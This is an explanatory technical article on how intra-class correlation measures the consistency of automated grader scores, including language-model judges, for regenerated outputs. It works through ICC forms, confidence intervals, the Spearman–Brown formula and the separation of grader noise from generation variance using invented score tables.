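# Reliability of automated scoring for language-model outputs: what intra-class correlation across regenerated outputs does and does not show

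## Automated graders and repeated scores: the background

An automated grader is a procedure that scores text without a person reading it. People who build and test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on automated graders because they need to evaluate far more exam answers, summaries, computer code, essays and stories than anyone could read. The grader is often a second language model that follows written instructions. Its scores can affect public rankings of models and, when developers use them in training, the kind of text a model learns to produce.

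A language model tends to write a different story each time it gets the same prompt, and a grader that is itself a language model may give the same story a 7 one day and an 8 the next. To find out how far to trust such scores, a researcher can have the model write each output again, score the new versions, and check whether the scores stay similar. The usual summary of this check is the intra-class correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than between versions of the same prompt's output. A high ICC means that the scores are consistent, but it doesn't show that they measure quality, which is hard to establish for creative writing because good readers disagree among themselves.

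### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, about four characters according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then samples one token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before the next step.

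Suppose a story has reached the words "The keeper opened the", and only three continuations are likely: "letter" with probability 0.5, "door" with 0.3 and "window" with 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 gives "letter", a number from 0.5 to 0.8 gives "door", and anything higher gives "window". The probabilities for each later word depend on the words before it, so a story in which the keeper opens the door can diverge from the letter version within a sentence and end with a different plot.

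Temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the more likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "letter" rises to 0.66 and that of "window" falls to 0.11; at 2, the two move closer together, to 0.42 and 0.26. Temperature 0 is a special case called greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, as *Sampling parameters*, the guide to one such program, explains. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, so a top-p of 0.8 would remove "window"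 from the example.

The random numbers come from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so with the same prompt, model and settings, it should give the same story word for word. A new seed gives different random numbers and usually a new story. Regeneration means producing a new output for the same prompt from the same model with a new seed.

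In practice, researchers control less of this than the account so far suggests. Google Cloud offers a seed setting on a "best effort" basis and uses a random seed by default. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists the seed as deprecated and does not guarantee identical output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Two earlier models already returned an error for any value other than the default, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). With models like these, a researcher regenerates a story by sending the prompt again and cannot lower the temperature to make a grader more consistent.

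Temperature 0 does not remove all variation either. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes from moment to moment. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds the same numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can avoid this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed for each request and repeats its output even above temperature 0, but runs about a third slower.

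### Why one run came to look like too little

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models, and many benchmark reports give a single number from a single run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, object that such a number cannot separate a real improvement from lucky sampling. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which presents a set of tools for repeated evaluation, similarly objects that the score is only one estimate of the outcome of a random process. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* opens with an example in which a colleague reruns yesterday's evaluation of ten models and the top two swap places, although the models have not changed. A different random seed can be enough to change the ranking. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that a small model with a favourable seed sometimes matched or beat a larger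 one, and that results on small test sets were especially sensitive to the seed.

Some developers now repeat runs as part of their routine testing. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives the mean and spread of three runs of each model on every benchmark, with only the seed changed between runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) distinguishes the randomness of sampling text, which averages out over many runs, from the randomness of having a limited set of test problems. Rerunning the same problems does not reduce the second kind.

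### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a fixed metric, a rule that computes a score from the text. It may check whether an answer matches the known solution, perhaps allowing for differences in spelling or in how a number is written. For a story, it might count words or spelling mistakes. A fixed metric gives the same text the same score every time, but it can't measure most of what readers want from a story because it needs something to count.

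A trained scorer is a model that takes a text and outputs a number directly. The best-known kind is the reward model, which developers fit to a large collection of human preferences and then use to train other models. Its calculation usually has no random step, so apart from rounding effects, it too gives an unchanged text the same score every time.

The dominant grader for open-ended work today is a language model with a rubric (a written list of criteria), which many authors call an "LLM judge". The sample instructions in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tell the model to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write out its reasoning before the score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses a stricter method for exam questions, in which the grader awards points against defined criteria and levels. In both cases the score is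 generated text, so seed and temperature affect grading in the same way they affect story writing. A different seed can produce different reasoning and a different score.

*Jais 3* dealt with this by running its graders greedily, so that they added no sampling variation. This is sensible when the aim is to study the models, but it hides how close a decision was. If a grader's probabilities for a story are 0.51 for a 7 and 0.49 for a 6, greedy decoding returns a 7 every time, and the score looks much more certain than it is.

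All these examples score one output at a time, which the literature calls pointwise scoring. The alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the grader sees two outputs and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with work that needs an absolute judgement, such as marking students' solutions. Pairwise comparison is attractive for stories because a grader can prefer one to another without deciding what a 7 means. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports that pairwise comparison can be biased towards answers in a certain position and affected by length, and adds that a bare ranking is a poor fit when graders must give reasons for a mark.

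An ICC needs a number for each output, so it suits pointwise scores but not pairwise verdicts, which are labels for pairs of outputs. Researchers who study repeated verdicts generally use agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. Even with pointwise scores, the ICC assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, so that the distance from a 3 to a 4 is the same as from an 8 to a 9.

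### True score, error and variance

Measurement theory starts from a very plain model. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average the same procedure would give over endless repetitions. The error is the difference between a particular score and that average, and over many repetitions the errors cancel out.

Variance measures the size of the error by how widely the scores spread around their mean. Suppose a grader scores one story five times and gives 7, 7, 8, 7 and 6. The mean is 7, and the scores differ from it by 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 2. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 0.7, and is easier to picture because it is in points on the grading scale.

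Variance is the preferred measure of spread because it can be split by source. If the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores, the variance of the observed scores equals the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, so a researcher can ask how much of the spread comes from each. If the errors are also independent of one another, the mean of four repeated scores has a quarter of the error variance of a single score.

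The true-score model does not specify what counts as a repetition, so the researcher has to decide. If the researcher repeats only the grading, the true score describes a particular story. If the language model also writes a new story each time, the true score describes how that model answers the prompt, and differences between stories count as error.

### Three ways to repeat a measurement

Suppose a model is prompted to write a 500-word story about a lighthouse keeper who opens a letter meant for someone else, and the grader gives the story a 7. A researcher who doubts that score can do three things.

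One way to get repeated scores is to run the grader again on the same story. This is called re-scoring, and it produced the five scores in the variance example. The text never changed, so all of the spread in those scores is grader noise. Re-scoring shows whether the grader would give this story the same score again. It gives no information about the model's next story, and it is pointless with a fixed metric because the score cannot change.

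Another approach is to regenerate the story several times and score each version once. The scores might be 7, 5, 8, 6 and 7. This tests how well one score represents what the model does with this prompt, which is what matters to a user who will get a new story anyway. The three runs of each *Jais 3* model follow this pattern. The 5 may belong to a weaker story, or to an ordinary story that the grader scored harshly. The spread in scores combines real differences between the regenerated stories (generation variance) with grader noise, and no calculation on these five numbers can separate the two.

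To separate them, the researcher has to regenerate the story and also score each version more than once. Here are some invented scores for three stories:

| | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 | Scoring 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Story B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Story C | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |

The text is constant within each row, so the spread along a row is grader noise, which has a variance of 0.33 in all three rows. The three row averages have a variance of 1.59. Grader noise accounts for 0.11 of that, because averaging three scores cuts the noise variance to a third. Subtracting it leaves about 1.48 for generation variance. Most of the spread in this example therefore comes from the stories, and Story B looks weaker by this grader's standards, which may not be good ones. Three stories are far too few for a firm estimate.

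Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about benchmarks in general. Without repeated trials, a researcher can't tell whether a model scored badly on a question because of a particular weakness on that question or because of an unlucky draw. Repetition requires more calls to the grader, nine in the example instead of three. An ICC also needs many prompts, whichever of these designs the researcher chooses, because it compares the spread of scores between prompts with the spread within them.

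### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it names. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. For example, if a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, someone who weighs 70 kilos will see 72 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable despite being wrong, because in the technical sense the error is zero and the true score is 72. The term "true score" is misleading here, since it refers to the stable part of a measurement, whether or not that part is correct.

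If a scale reads two kilos too high, weighing the same person a hundred times would not reveal the error, because adding a constant to every reading does not change the variance. Finding the error requires an outside reference, such as a weight that someone has already checked. The equivalent in a grader is a grader offset, a steady tendency to score higher or lower than other graders do.

A scale that always reads two kilos too high has a fairly harmless fault, because it still ranks people correctly and anyone who knows about the error can subtract it. A grader that in effect rewards length, always giving longer stories higher marks, would have a worse fault. Its scores would repeat very well, but they would rank the stories by word count rather than literary quality, and no amount of re-scoring would reveal this.

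Stanford AIMS Lab treats reliability as a necessary condition of validity, since a scale whose readings vary by ten kilos is useless for weighing people. Applying this condition to regenerated text takes some care. If the model's five lighthouse stories differ in quality, a good grader should give them different scores, and the disagreement between the scores is then not a grading error.

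## Intra-class correlation: definition, forms and a worked calculation

An ICC is close to 1 when scores differ much more between prompts than between outputs from the same prompt, and close to 0 when two outputs from the same prompt differ in score as much as two from different prompts. Several coefficients are called ICC, and they can give quite different values for the same scores.

### The one-way model

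The simplest ICC rests on what statisticians call the one-way random-effects model. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each measurement as a sum of three parts:

score = grand mean + target effect + deviation

For regenerated outputs, the grand mean is the average score over all the prompts the study might have drawn. The target effect is the difference between one prompt's long-run average score and the grand mean, so every output from that prompt shares it. The deviation is specific to each score and reflects both grader noise and real differences between the prompt's outputs. The assumptions are that target effects and deviations are independent of each other and have means of zero, and that deviations have the same variance for every prompt.

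Let B be the variance of the target effects (between prompts) and W the variance of the deviations (within prompts). The ICC is then the between-prompt share of the total:

ICC = B / (B + W)

This ratio is also the correlation between two scores for the same prompt. The two outputs have the same target effect and separate deviations, so the covariance of their scores is B. Each score has variance B + W, so the correlation is B / (B + W).

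### Estimating the ICC from a table of scores

B and W are defined over an unlimited population of prompts and outputs, so a study has to estimate them from n prompts with k regenerations each.

W is easier to estimate. The researcher computes the variance of the k scores within each prompt and averages these variances over the prompts. This average is the mean square within (MSW), and its expected value is W.

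For B, the natural starting point is the variance of the prompt means. But a prompt mean still contains some noise, namely the average of k deviations, which has variance W/k. The variance of the prompt means therefore has an expected value of B + W/k. Multiplying it by k gives the mean square between, MSB, and the two expected values are:

expected MSB = kB + W

expected MSW = W

Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by k gives an estimate of B, which is (MSB − MSW)/k. Putting both estimates into B / (B + W) and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the usual formula:

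ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) MSW)

Here are invented scores for four prompts with three regenerations each:

| Prompt | Scores | Mean | Squared deviations from the mean, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 6, 7, 5 | 6 | 2 |

The grand mean is 6, and the prompt means differ from it by 2, 0, −2 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 8. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of prompts, gives a variance of 2.67, and multiplying by k = 3 gives MSB = 8.

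The squared deviations within prompts also add up to 8. Each prompt has three scores, and estimating their mean leaves two degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the spread) per prompt, or eight in all. So MSW = 8/8 = 1.

ICC = (8 − 1) / (8 + 2 × 1) = 7/10 = 0.70

The estimate of B is 7/3, or about 2.33, and W is 1, so about 70% of the variance of a single score lies between prompts.

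### The uncorrected variance of the means

The variance of the prompt means is larger than B because it also includes the noise left in each mean, which is MSW/k = 0.33 in the example. Using this variance as B, without subtracting the noise, gives 2.67 / (2.67 + 1) = 0.73 instead of 0.70.

Stanford AIMS Lab derives the same bias for benchmarks, where models' estimated abilities vary more than their true abilities. The variance of the estimates is too large by their average squared standard error, and subtracting this amount removes the bias. The error shrinks as the number of items grows, so the correction hardly matters on a long benchmark. It does matter in regeneration studies, which often have only two or three outputs per prompt.

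The shortcut overestimates the ICC most when reliability is low. With two regenerations and a true ICC of 0.30, it gives about 0.48. With three regenerations and no stable differences between prompts, the true ICC is 0, but the shortcut gives about 0.25.

Two similar mistakes are easy to make in a spreadsheet. One is dividing the between-prompt sum of squares by the total sum of squares, which gives 24/32 = 0.75 for the example. The other is dividing the variance of the four means by the variance of all twelve scores, which gives 0.92.

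### The confidence interval

Four prompts are too few to estimate the ICC precisely, as a 95% confidence interval shows. The interval is calculated from the ratio F = MSB/MSW, which is 8 here. If the deviations and target effects are normally distributed and the true ICC is ρ, then F divided by 1 + kρ/(1 − ρ) follows the F distribution with n − 1 = 3 and n(k − 1) = 8 degrees of freedom. The interval contains every ρ for which the result of this division falls in the middle 95% of that distribution.

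For the lower limit, the researcher divides F by 5.42, the value that this distribution exceeds only 2.5% of the time. The result is 1.48, so the lower limit is (1.48 − 1) / (1.48 + 2) = 0.14. For the upper limit, the researcher swaps the degrees of freedom, which changes the 2.5% value to 14.54, and multiplies F by that value. The result is 116.3, so the upper limit is (116.3 − 1) / (116.3 + 2) = 0.97.

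So the data are consistent with a true ICC anywhere from 0.14 to 0.97. The interval excludes zero, which is evidence that the prompts differ in their average scores, but it is too wide to show whether the score is nearly useless or nearly perfect.

More regenerations help less than one might hope. These are the intervals that go with an estimate of 0.70 in larger studies:

| Prompts | Regenerations per prompt | Total scores | 95% interval |
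|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.14 to 0.97 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.61 to 0.78 |

With four prompts, the study has only four target effects to estimate B from, however well it measures each one. Spreading the same 120 scores over 30 prompts halves the width of the interval. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, recommend at least 30 varied subjects and three raters where possible. That is a sensible minimum, but the interval is still fairly wide at an ICC near 0.70.

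### Averaging and the Spearman–Brown formula

The 0.70 describes a single score. If the researcher plans to generate three outputs for every prompt and report their mean, the relevant error variance is W/3. The ICC of the mean of k scores is

(MSB − MSW) / MSB = 7/8 = 0.875

The Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers have used for over a century to predict the effect of lengthening a test, gives the same answer from the single-score value. For the mean of m scores it is

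m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With m = 3 this is 2.1/2.4 = 0.875. With m = 10 it is 7/7.3 = 0.96.

A researcher can report the 0.96 using only the twelve scores in the table, without collecting ten per prompt, because the formula extrapolates. The grader is no better than it was at 0.70. The higher figure applies only if someone actually averages ten scores, so a user who receives one output with one score still has a score with a reliability of 0.70.

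Single-score and average-score ICCs can differ widely in published work. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes a set of emotional speech recordings, reports a one-way ICC of 0.751 for a single listener and 0.99 for the average of the listeners. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an increase that large requires more than twenty ratings per recording. Koo and Li's rule is to use the single-score form if people will rely on one score and the average form if they will rely on a mean.

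The formula can also give the number of scores needed to reach a desired reliability. Starting from 0.70, a reliability of 0.90 takes four scores per prompt. At the lower end of the interval, 0.14, it would take more than fifty, and at the upper end only one. A pilot study with four prompts therefore can't reliably show how many scores per prompt a large evaluation needs.

### Pearson correlation and percentage agreement

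Repeated scores need their own coefficient because the ordinary (Pearson) correlation can miss disagreement between them. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, whatever the line. Suppose four stories get scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7 on one occasion and 6, 7, 8 and 9 on another. The Pearson correlation is a perfect 1 even though every score went up by two points. The one-way ICC is only 0.25 because the shift counts as disagreement.

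Pearson's coefficient also requires one score in each pair to be labelled the first. Twins and brothers often have no natural order, and neither do regenerated outputs. In the worked table, where the order of the outputs is arbitrary, the Pearson correlation is 0.75 between the first and second scores, 0.92 between the first and third, and 0.60 between the second and third. The intra-class correlation avoids this problem by measuring every score against one common mean and one common variance.

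Ronald Fisher gave this idea a chapter in his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, first published in 1925. He connected it with the analysis of variance, which splits variance by source and produces MSB and MSW. The 1954 date that Koo and Li give for the coefficient is the year of a late edition of Fisher's book. The biologist J. Arthur Harris published shortcuts for calculating the coefficient as early as 1913.

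Percentage agreement, the share of pairs of scores that match, measures something different. No two scores for the same prompt match in the worked table, so exact agreement is 0% while the ICC is 0.70. Agreement can also be high when the ICC is low. If a grader scores two outputs for each of ten prompts and gives nineteen 7s and one 8, agreement is 90% but the ICC is exactly 0, because the scores don't distinguish the prompts from one another.

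### Six forms, ten forms

Psychologists and doctors often have the same few raters judge every patient, and the one-way model does not account for this. *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) gave guidelines for choosing among six forms of the coefficient, and McGraw and Wong extended the list to ten in 1996. Most of the names come from three distinctions: one-way or two-way, single score or mean, and absolute agreement or consistency.

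A two-way form adds a column effect to the model. If the columns are raters, the column effect is each rater's offset. Absolute agreement counts differences between offsets as error. Consistency excludes them, so it measures only whether the raters keep the same distances between the targets. McGraw and Wong also distinguish between raters drawn from a larger pool and raters who are the only ones of interest, which brings the total to ten forms. Koo and Li point out that this distinction changes the interpretation but not the formula.

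The next table applies the six formulas to the worked example. MSC is the mean square between columns, and MSE is the mean square that remains after removing both row and column effects. The last column uses the same twelve scores, with each prompt's three scores sorted from highest to lowest.

| Form (Shrout and Fleiss; McGraw and Wong) | Formula | Original order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, single: ICC(1,1); ICC(1) | (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
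| One-way, mean: ICC(1,k); ICC(k) | (MSB − MSW) / MSB | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agreement, single: ICC(2,1); ICC(A,1) | (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSC − MSE)) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, mean: ICC(2,k); ICC(A,k) | (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (MSC − MSE)/n) | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Consistency, single: ICC(3,1); ICC(C,1) | (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Consistency, mean: ICC(3,k); ICC(C,k) | (MSB − MSE) / MSB | 0.84 | 1.00 |

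Sorting raises the consistency coefficient from 0.64 to 1.00, even though the outputs, the grader and the scores stay the same. This happens because each prompt's three scores happen to be its mean, one point above it and one point below it. After sorting, the first column always holds the score one point above the mean, so the two-way formula treats that difference as a column effect and removes it. The one-way coefficients do not change.

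People also introduce errors when they copy the formulas. Koo and Li's table prints k + 1 where the one-way denominator needs k − 1, which would change 0.70 to 0.58. The table in *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) has MSE where the one-way formulas need MSW, which turns them into the consistency formulas and gives a result of 0.64.

### The form that suits regeneration

The sorted table shows why regenerated outputs call for the one-way form. A two-way analysis assumes that the scores in each column have something in common, such as the habits of the rater who gave them. Scores for outputs generated with the same seed on different prompts share only the seed number. The random draws that select "door" in a lighthouse story select unrelated words in a wedding story, because the word probabilities differ.

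ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, describe the difference as one of nesting and crossing. In a crossed design, every rater scores every subject. In a nested design, each subject has its own raters, and a rater's general tendency cannot be told apart from that rater's reaction to the particular subject. The distinction between agreement and consistency then disappears, which leaves only two forms, the single score and the mean. Regenerations are nested within prompts in just this way.

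Koo and Li instead recommend a two-way form with absolute agreement for repeated measurements by one instrument or rater, arguing that such measurements are not a random sample. This makes sense when patients take the same test on Monday and Thursday, since they may all improve with practice or the equipment may drift. It would also make sense for regeneration if a researcher produced and scored all the first outputs in March and all the second ones in June. Each column would then represent a date, and anything that changed between the dates would affect all the prompts together. Generating and scoring the outputs in random order keeps such an effect from lining up with the columns.

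When a column effect is in doubt, Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three single-score forms. If they nearly coincide, the one-way value is sufficient. If consistency clearly exceeds absolute agreement, there is a column effect, and the one-way formula then estimates neither of the other two quantities correctly. The ratio MSC/MSE formally tests for this effect. In the original order of the worked example it is 0.2, well below the average of about 1 expected by chance alone, so there is no sign of a column effect. The check is useful only if the columns had a meaning before anyone looked at the scores. In the sorted table, it would show a strong effect created by the sorting.

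Two-way forms suit panels of graders because panels are a crossed design. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues had three language models judge 1,023 responses to tasks such as blending two unrelated ideas into a new one. Their ICC(2,3), the agreement form for the mean of three judges, ranges from 0.48 to 0.67 across five criteria. This form is the right one because the benchmark uses that mean as its score. Inverting the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.24 to 0.40 for a single judge from the panel, which is the relevant range for anyone using one judge to save money.

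The choice of ICC in *Metric Match* is harder to defend. Unell and colleagues want to know whether a language-model grader can replace human annotators, and they use ICC(3,k) with one model score and one human score per text. This measures the reliability of the average of the two scores, but anyone who replaces the human annotators will have only the model's score. ICC(3,k) also measures consistency, so it ignores any constant difference between the model's scores and the humans'. The paper tests thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for accepting a grader, which correspond to single-score ICCs of only 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67.

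### Negative estimates and scores that do not fit the model

The estimated ICC is negative whenever MSB is smaller than MSW, even though the share of variance it estimates cannot be. The lowest possible estimate is −1/(k − 1), or −0.5 with three regenerations, which occurs when all the prompt means are equal. Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative value as an unlucky estimate, most likely in small samples. If the true ICC were 0, a study with four prompts and three regenerations would get a negative estimate about 56% of the time. A researcher who averages the ICCs of several criteria should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero raises the average.

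A clearly negative ICC in a large study needs another explanation, because the one-way model does not allow the true ICC to be negative. The grader may have been given all the outputs for a prompt together and spread its scores over the scale to rank them. A high score for one output would then make lower scores for the others more likely, so the deviations would no longer be independent.

Scores that cluster at the top of the scale can also distort the ICC. If the scale in the worked example had ended at 5, with every higher score recorded as a 5, ten of the twelve scores would be 5s. Exact agreement within prompts would rise from 0% to 75%, but the ICC would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, because the ceiling removes most of the noise and an even larger share of the difference between prompts. A ceiling can also raise the ICC. If half the prompts always get top marks and the rest score far lower,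 the ceiling hides the noise in the top half. In both cases, the assumption of equally large deviations fails, so a histogram of the scores should accompany the ICC.

The ICC assumes equal steps between scores, but most rubric scores are ordinal, so only their order is certain. If the steps from 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9 counted double in the worked example, the ICC would be 0.68 instead of 0.70. The change may often be this small, and a researcher can check by trying a few plausible spacings. Krippendorff's alpha can use the order of the scores without assuming equal steps. As Unell and colleagues explain, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. With squared numerical differences, alpha behaves much like a one-way ICC and is 0.66 for the worked table. With an ordinal distance,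 it depends on how many scores lie between two categories.

Binary scores, such as pass or fail, reduce the ICC more. If a score of 6 or higher counts as a pass, the ICC in the example drops to 0.42. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a single pass/fail result depends partly on chance even when prompts have different pass rates. Suppose half the prompts pass 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. The ICC of one pass/fail score is then only 0.12, while the ICC of the mean of twenty scores per prompt would be 0.73.

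Stanford AIMS Lab excludes the chance variation in individual pass/fail results by defining reliability on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of passing). This figure describes underlying tendencies rather than observed results, so it is not comparable with an ICC computed from zeros and ones, and a paper should state which it reports. The interval from the F distribution is also doubtful for binary scores and for scores near a ceiling, since neither is close to normally distributed. A common substitute is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the ICC each time and uses the spread of the results to set the interval. The bootstrap also needs a good number of prompts.

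### Verbal labels

Two sets of verbal labels for intra-class correlation coefficients are widely used, one from Koo and Li and the other published by the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti in 1994.

| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | poor | poor |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | poor | fair |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | moderate | fair |
| 0.60 to 0.74 | moderate | good |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | good | excellent |
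| Above 0.90 | excellent | excellent |

The worked example is "moderate" by Koo and Li's cut-offs and "good" by Cicchetti's, and its three-score mean is "good" by Koo and Li's and "excellent" by Cicchetti's. Schapiro and colleagues use Cicchetti's labels and call their panel fair to good, but it would be poor to moderate under Koo and Li's. The speech corpus paper quotes Cicchetti's cut-offs but credits them to Koo and Li, so readers can misinterpret a label even when a paper names its source.

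Koo and Li take their cut-offs from a textbook on clinical research and state that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. Cicchetti offered his as guidelines and rules of thumb for psychological tests. Neither scale is based on a calculation of what happens when people act on scores of a given reliability. Both are conventions from fields that measure people, and applying them to a grader of generated stories is only a habit.

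Koo and Li say their labels should describe the whole 95% interval rather than the estimate, a useful condition that many users of the labels drop. In their own example, an ICC of 0.932 has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call it "good to excellent". By the same rule, the worked example is "poor to excellent", which fairly describes what twelve scores can establish. The choice of form matters as much as the choice of label. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that reliability for the same dataset can be labeled anything from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient, and that this lets researchers choose the most flattering one.

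Liljequist and colleagues say that whether a value is good enough should depend on the intended use, and for that the error in points is often more helpful than a label such as "good". The square root of MSW is the standard error of measurement, or the typical size of the error in one score. In the worked example it is 1 point, so the difference between two single scores has a typical error of about 1.4 points. If two prompts had the same true score, their single scores would still differ by two points or more about 16% of the time. That might be tolerable for someone averaging over hundreds of prompts, but it is probably too much for someone who discards every story that scores below 6.

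## Grader noise and real differences between regenerated outputs

The one-way model combines generation variance and grader noise in its within-prompt variance W, so the ICC cannot show which is larger. This matters because a noisy grader needs to be replaced or have its scores averaged, whereas differences in story quality may simply come from the model writing varied stories.

### The nested model

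Separating the two takes a model with a third level, in which each prompt has several outputs and each output has several scorings:

score = grand mean + prompt effect + output effect + scoring error

The output effect is the difference between one output's long-run average score and the average for its prompt. The scoring error is whatever changes when the grader reads the same text again. Let B be the variance of the prompt effects, as before, G the generation variance and N the grader noise. If the grader scores each output once, W is G + N. The two coefficients are:

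regeneration ICC = B / (B + G + N)

re-scoring reliability = (B + G) / (B + G + N)

The regeneration ICC and re-scoring reliability differ only in that the first counts G, the variance that comes from generation, as error and the second counts it as signal. Re-scoring reliability is therefore never below the regeneration ICC, and the gap between them is G's share of the total variance. This variance is real only in the sense that the grader's scores reflect something stable in the text, which might be a weak ending or just length.

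To estimate the three variances, a researcher needs n prompts, k regenerations of each and r scorings of every output, and computes three mean squares:

- The scoring mean square (MSS) is the average variance among repeated scores of the same output. Its expected value is N.
- The output mean square (MSO) is r times the average variance among the output means within a prompt. Its expected value is rG + N.
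- The prompt mean square (MSP) is kr times the variance of the prompt means. Its expected value is krB + rG + N.

Subtracting neighbouring lines gives the estimates:

N = MSS

G = (MSO − MSS) / r

B = (MSP − MSO) / (kr)

Suppose the grader reads the twelve outputs from the earlier worked example a second time. Each cell below shows the old score followed by the new one.

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
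|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9 | 7, 7 | 9, 8 |
| B | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 7, 7 |
| C | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |
| D | 6, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 6 |

For each prompt, the scores of two of the three outputs changed by a point and one stayed the same. A one-point change gives a variance of 0.5, so MSS, the average variance within outputs, is 0.33. The output means for prompt A are 8.5, 7 and 8.5, with a variance of 0.75. The other prompts have the same variance, so MSO is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The prompt means are still 8, 6, 4 and 6, with a variance of 2.67, so MSP is 6 × 2.67 = 16.

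The estimates are N = 0.33, G = (1.5 − 0.33)/2 = 0.58 and B = (16 − 1.5)/6 = 2.42. The regeneration ICC is 2.42/3.33 = 0.73, close to the 0.70 from the first scores alone, and the re-scoring reliability is 3.00/3.33 = 0.90. Nearly two thirds of the within-prompt variance comes from differences between outputs, and the rest comes from the grader. These estimates are rough because they use only four prompts and twelve outputs.

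### The same ICC from different causes

The next table compares two invented evaluations with the same prompt variance and the same ICC.

| | Uneven outputs | Wavering grader |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt variance B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Generation variance G | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Grader noise N | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Regeneration ICC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Re-scoring reliability | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Typical grader error, √N | 0.45 points | 1.34 points |
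| Reliability among outputs of one prompt, G/(G + N) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Regeneration ICC with ten scorings averaged per output | 0.52 | 0.84 |

When the regenerated outputs differ in quality, the low ICC comes from those differences rather than from grader noise. Averaging more scorings of each output hardly raises the ICC, which could not exceed B/(B + G), or 0.53, even with unlimited scorings. The same limit is 0.91 when the ICC is low because the grader scores the same output inconsistently.

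Reliability among outputs of one prompt matters when someone generates several stories and keeps the one with the highest score. This works if the outputs are uneven, at least by the grader's own standards, because 90% of the variance between scores for one prompt reflects stable differences between stories, but if the grader is inconsistent, which story scores highest is mostly due to chance.

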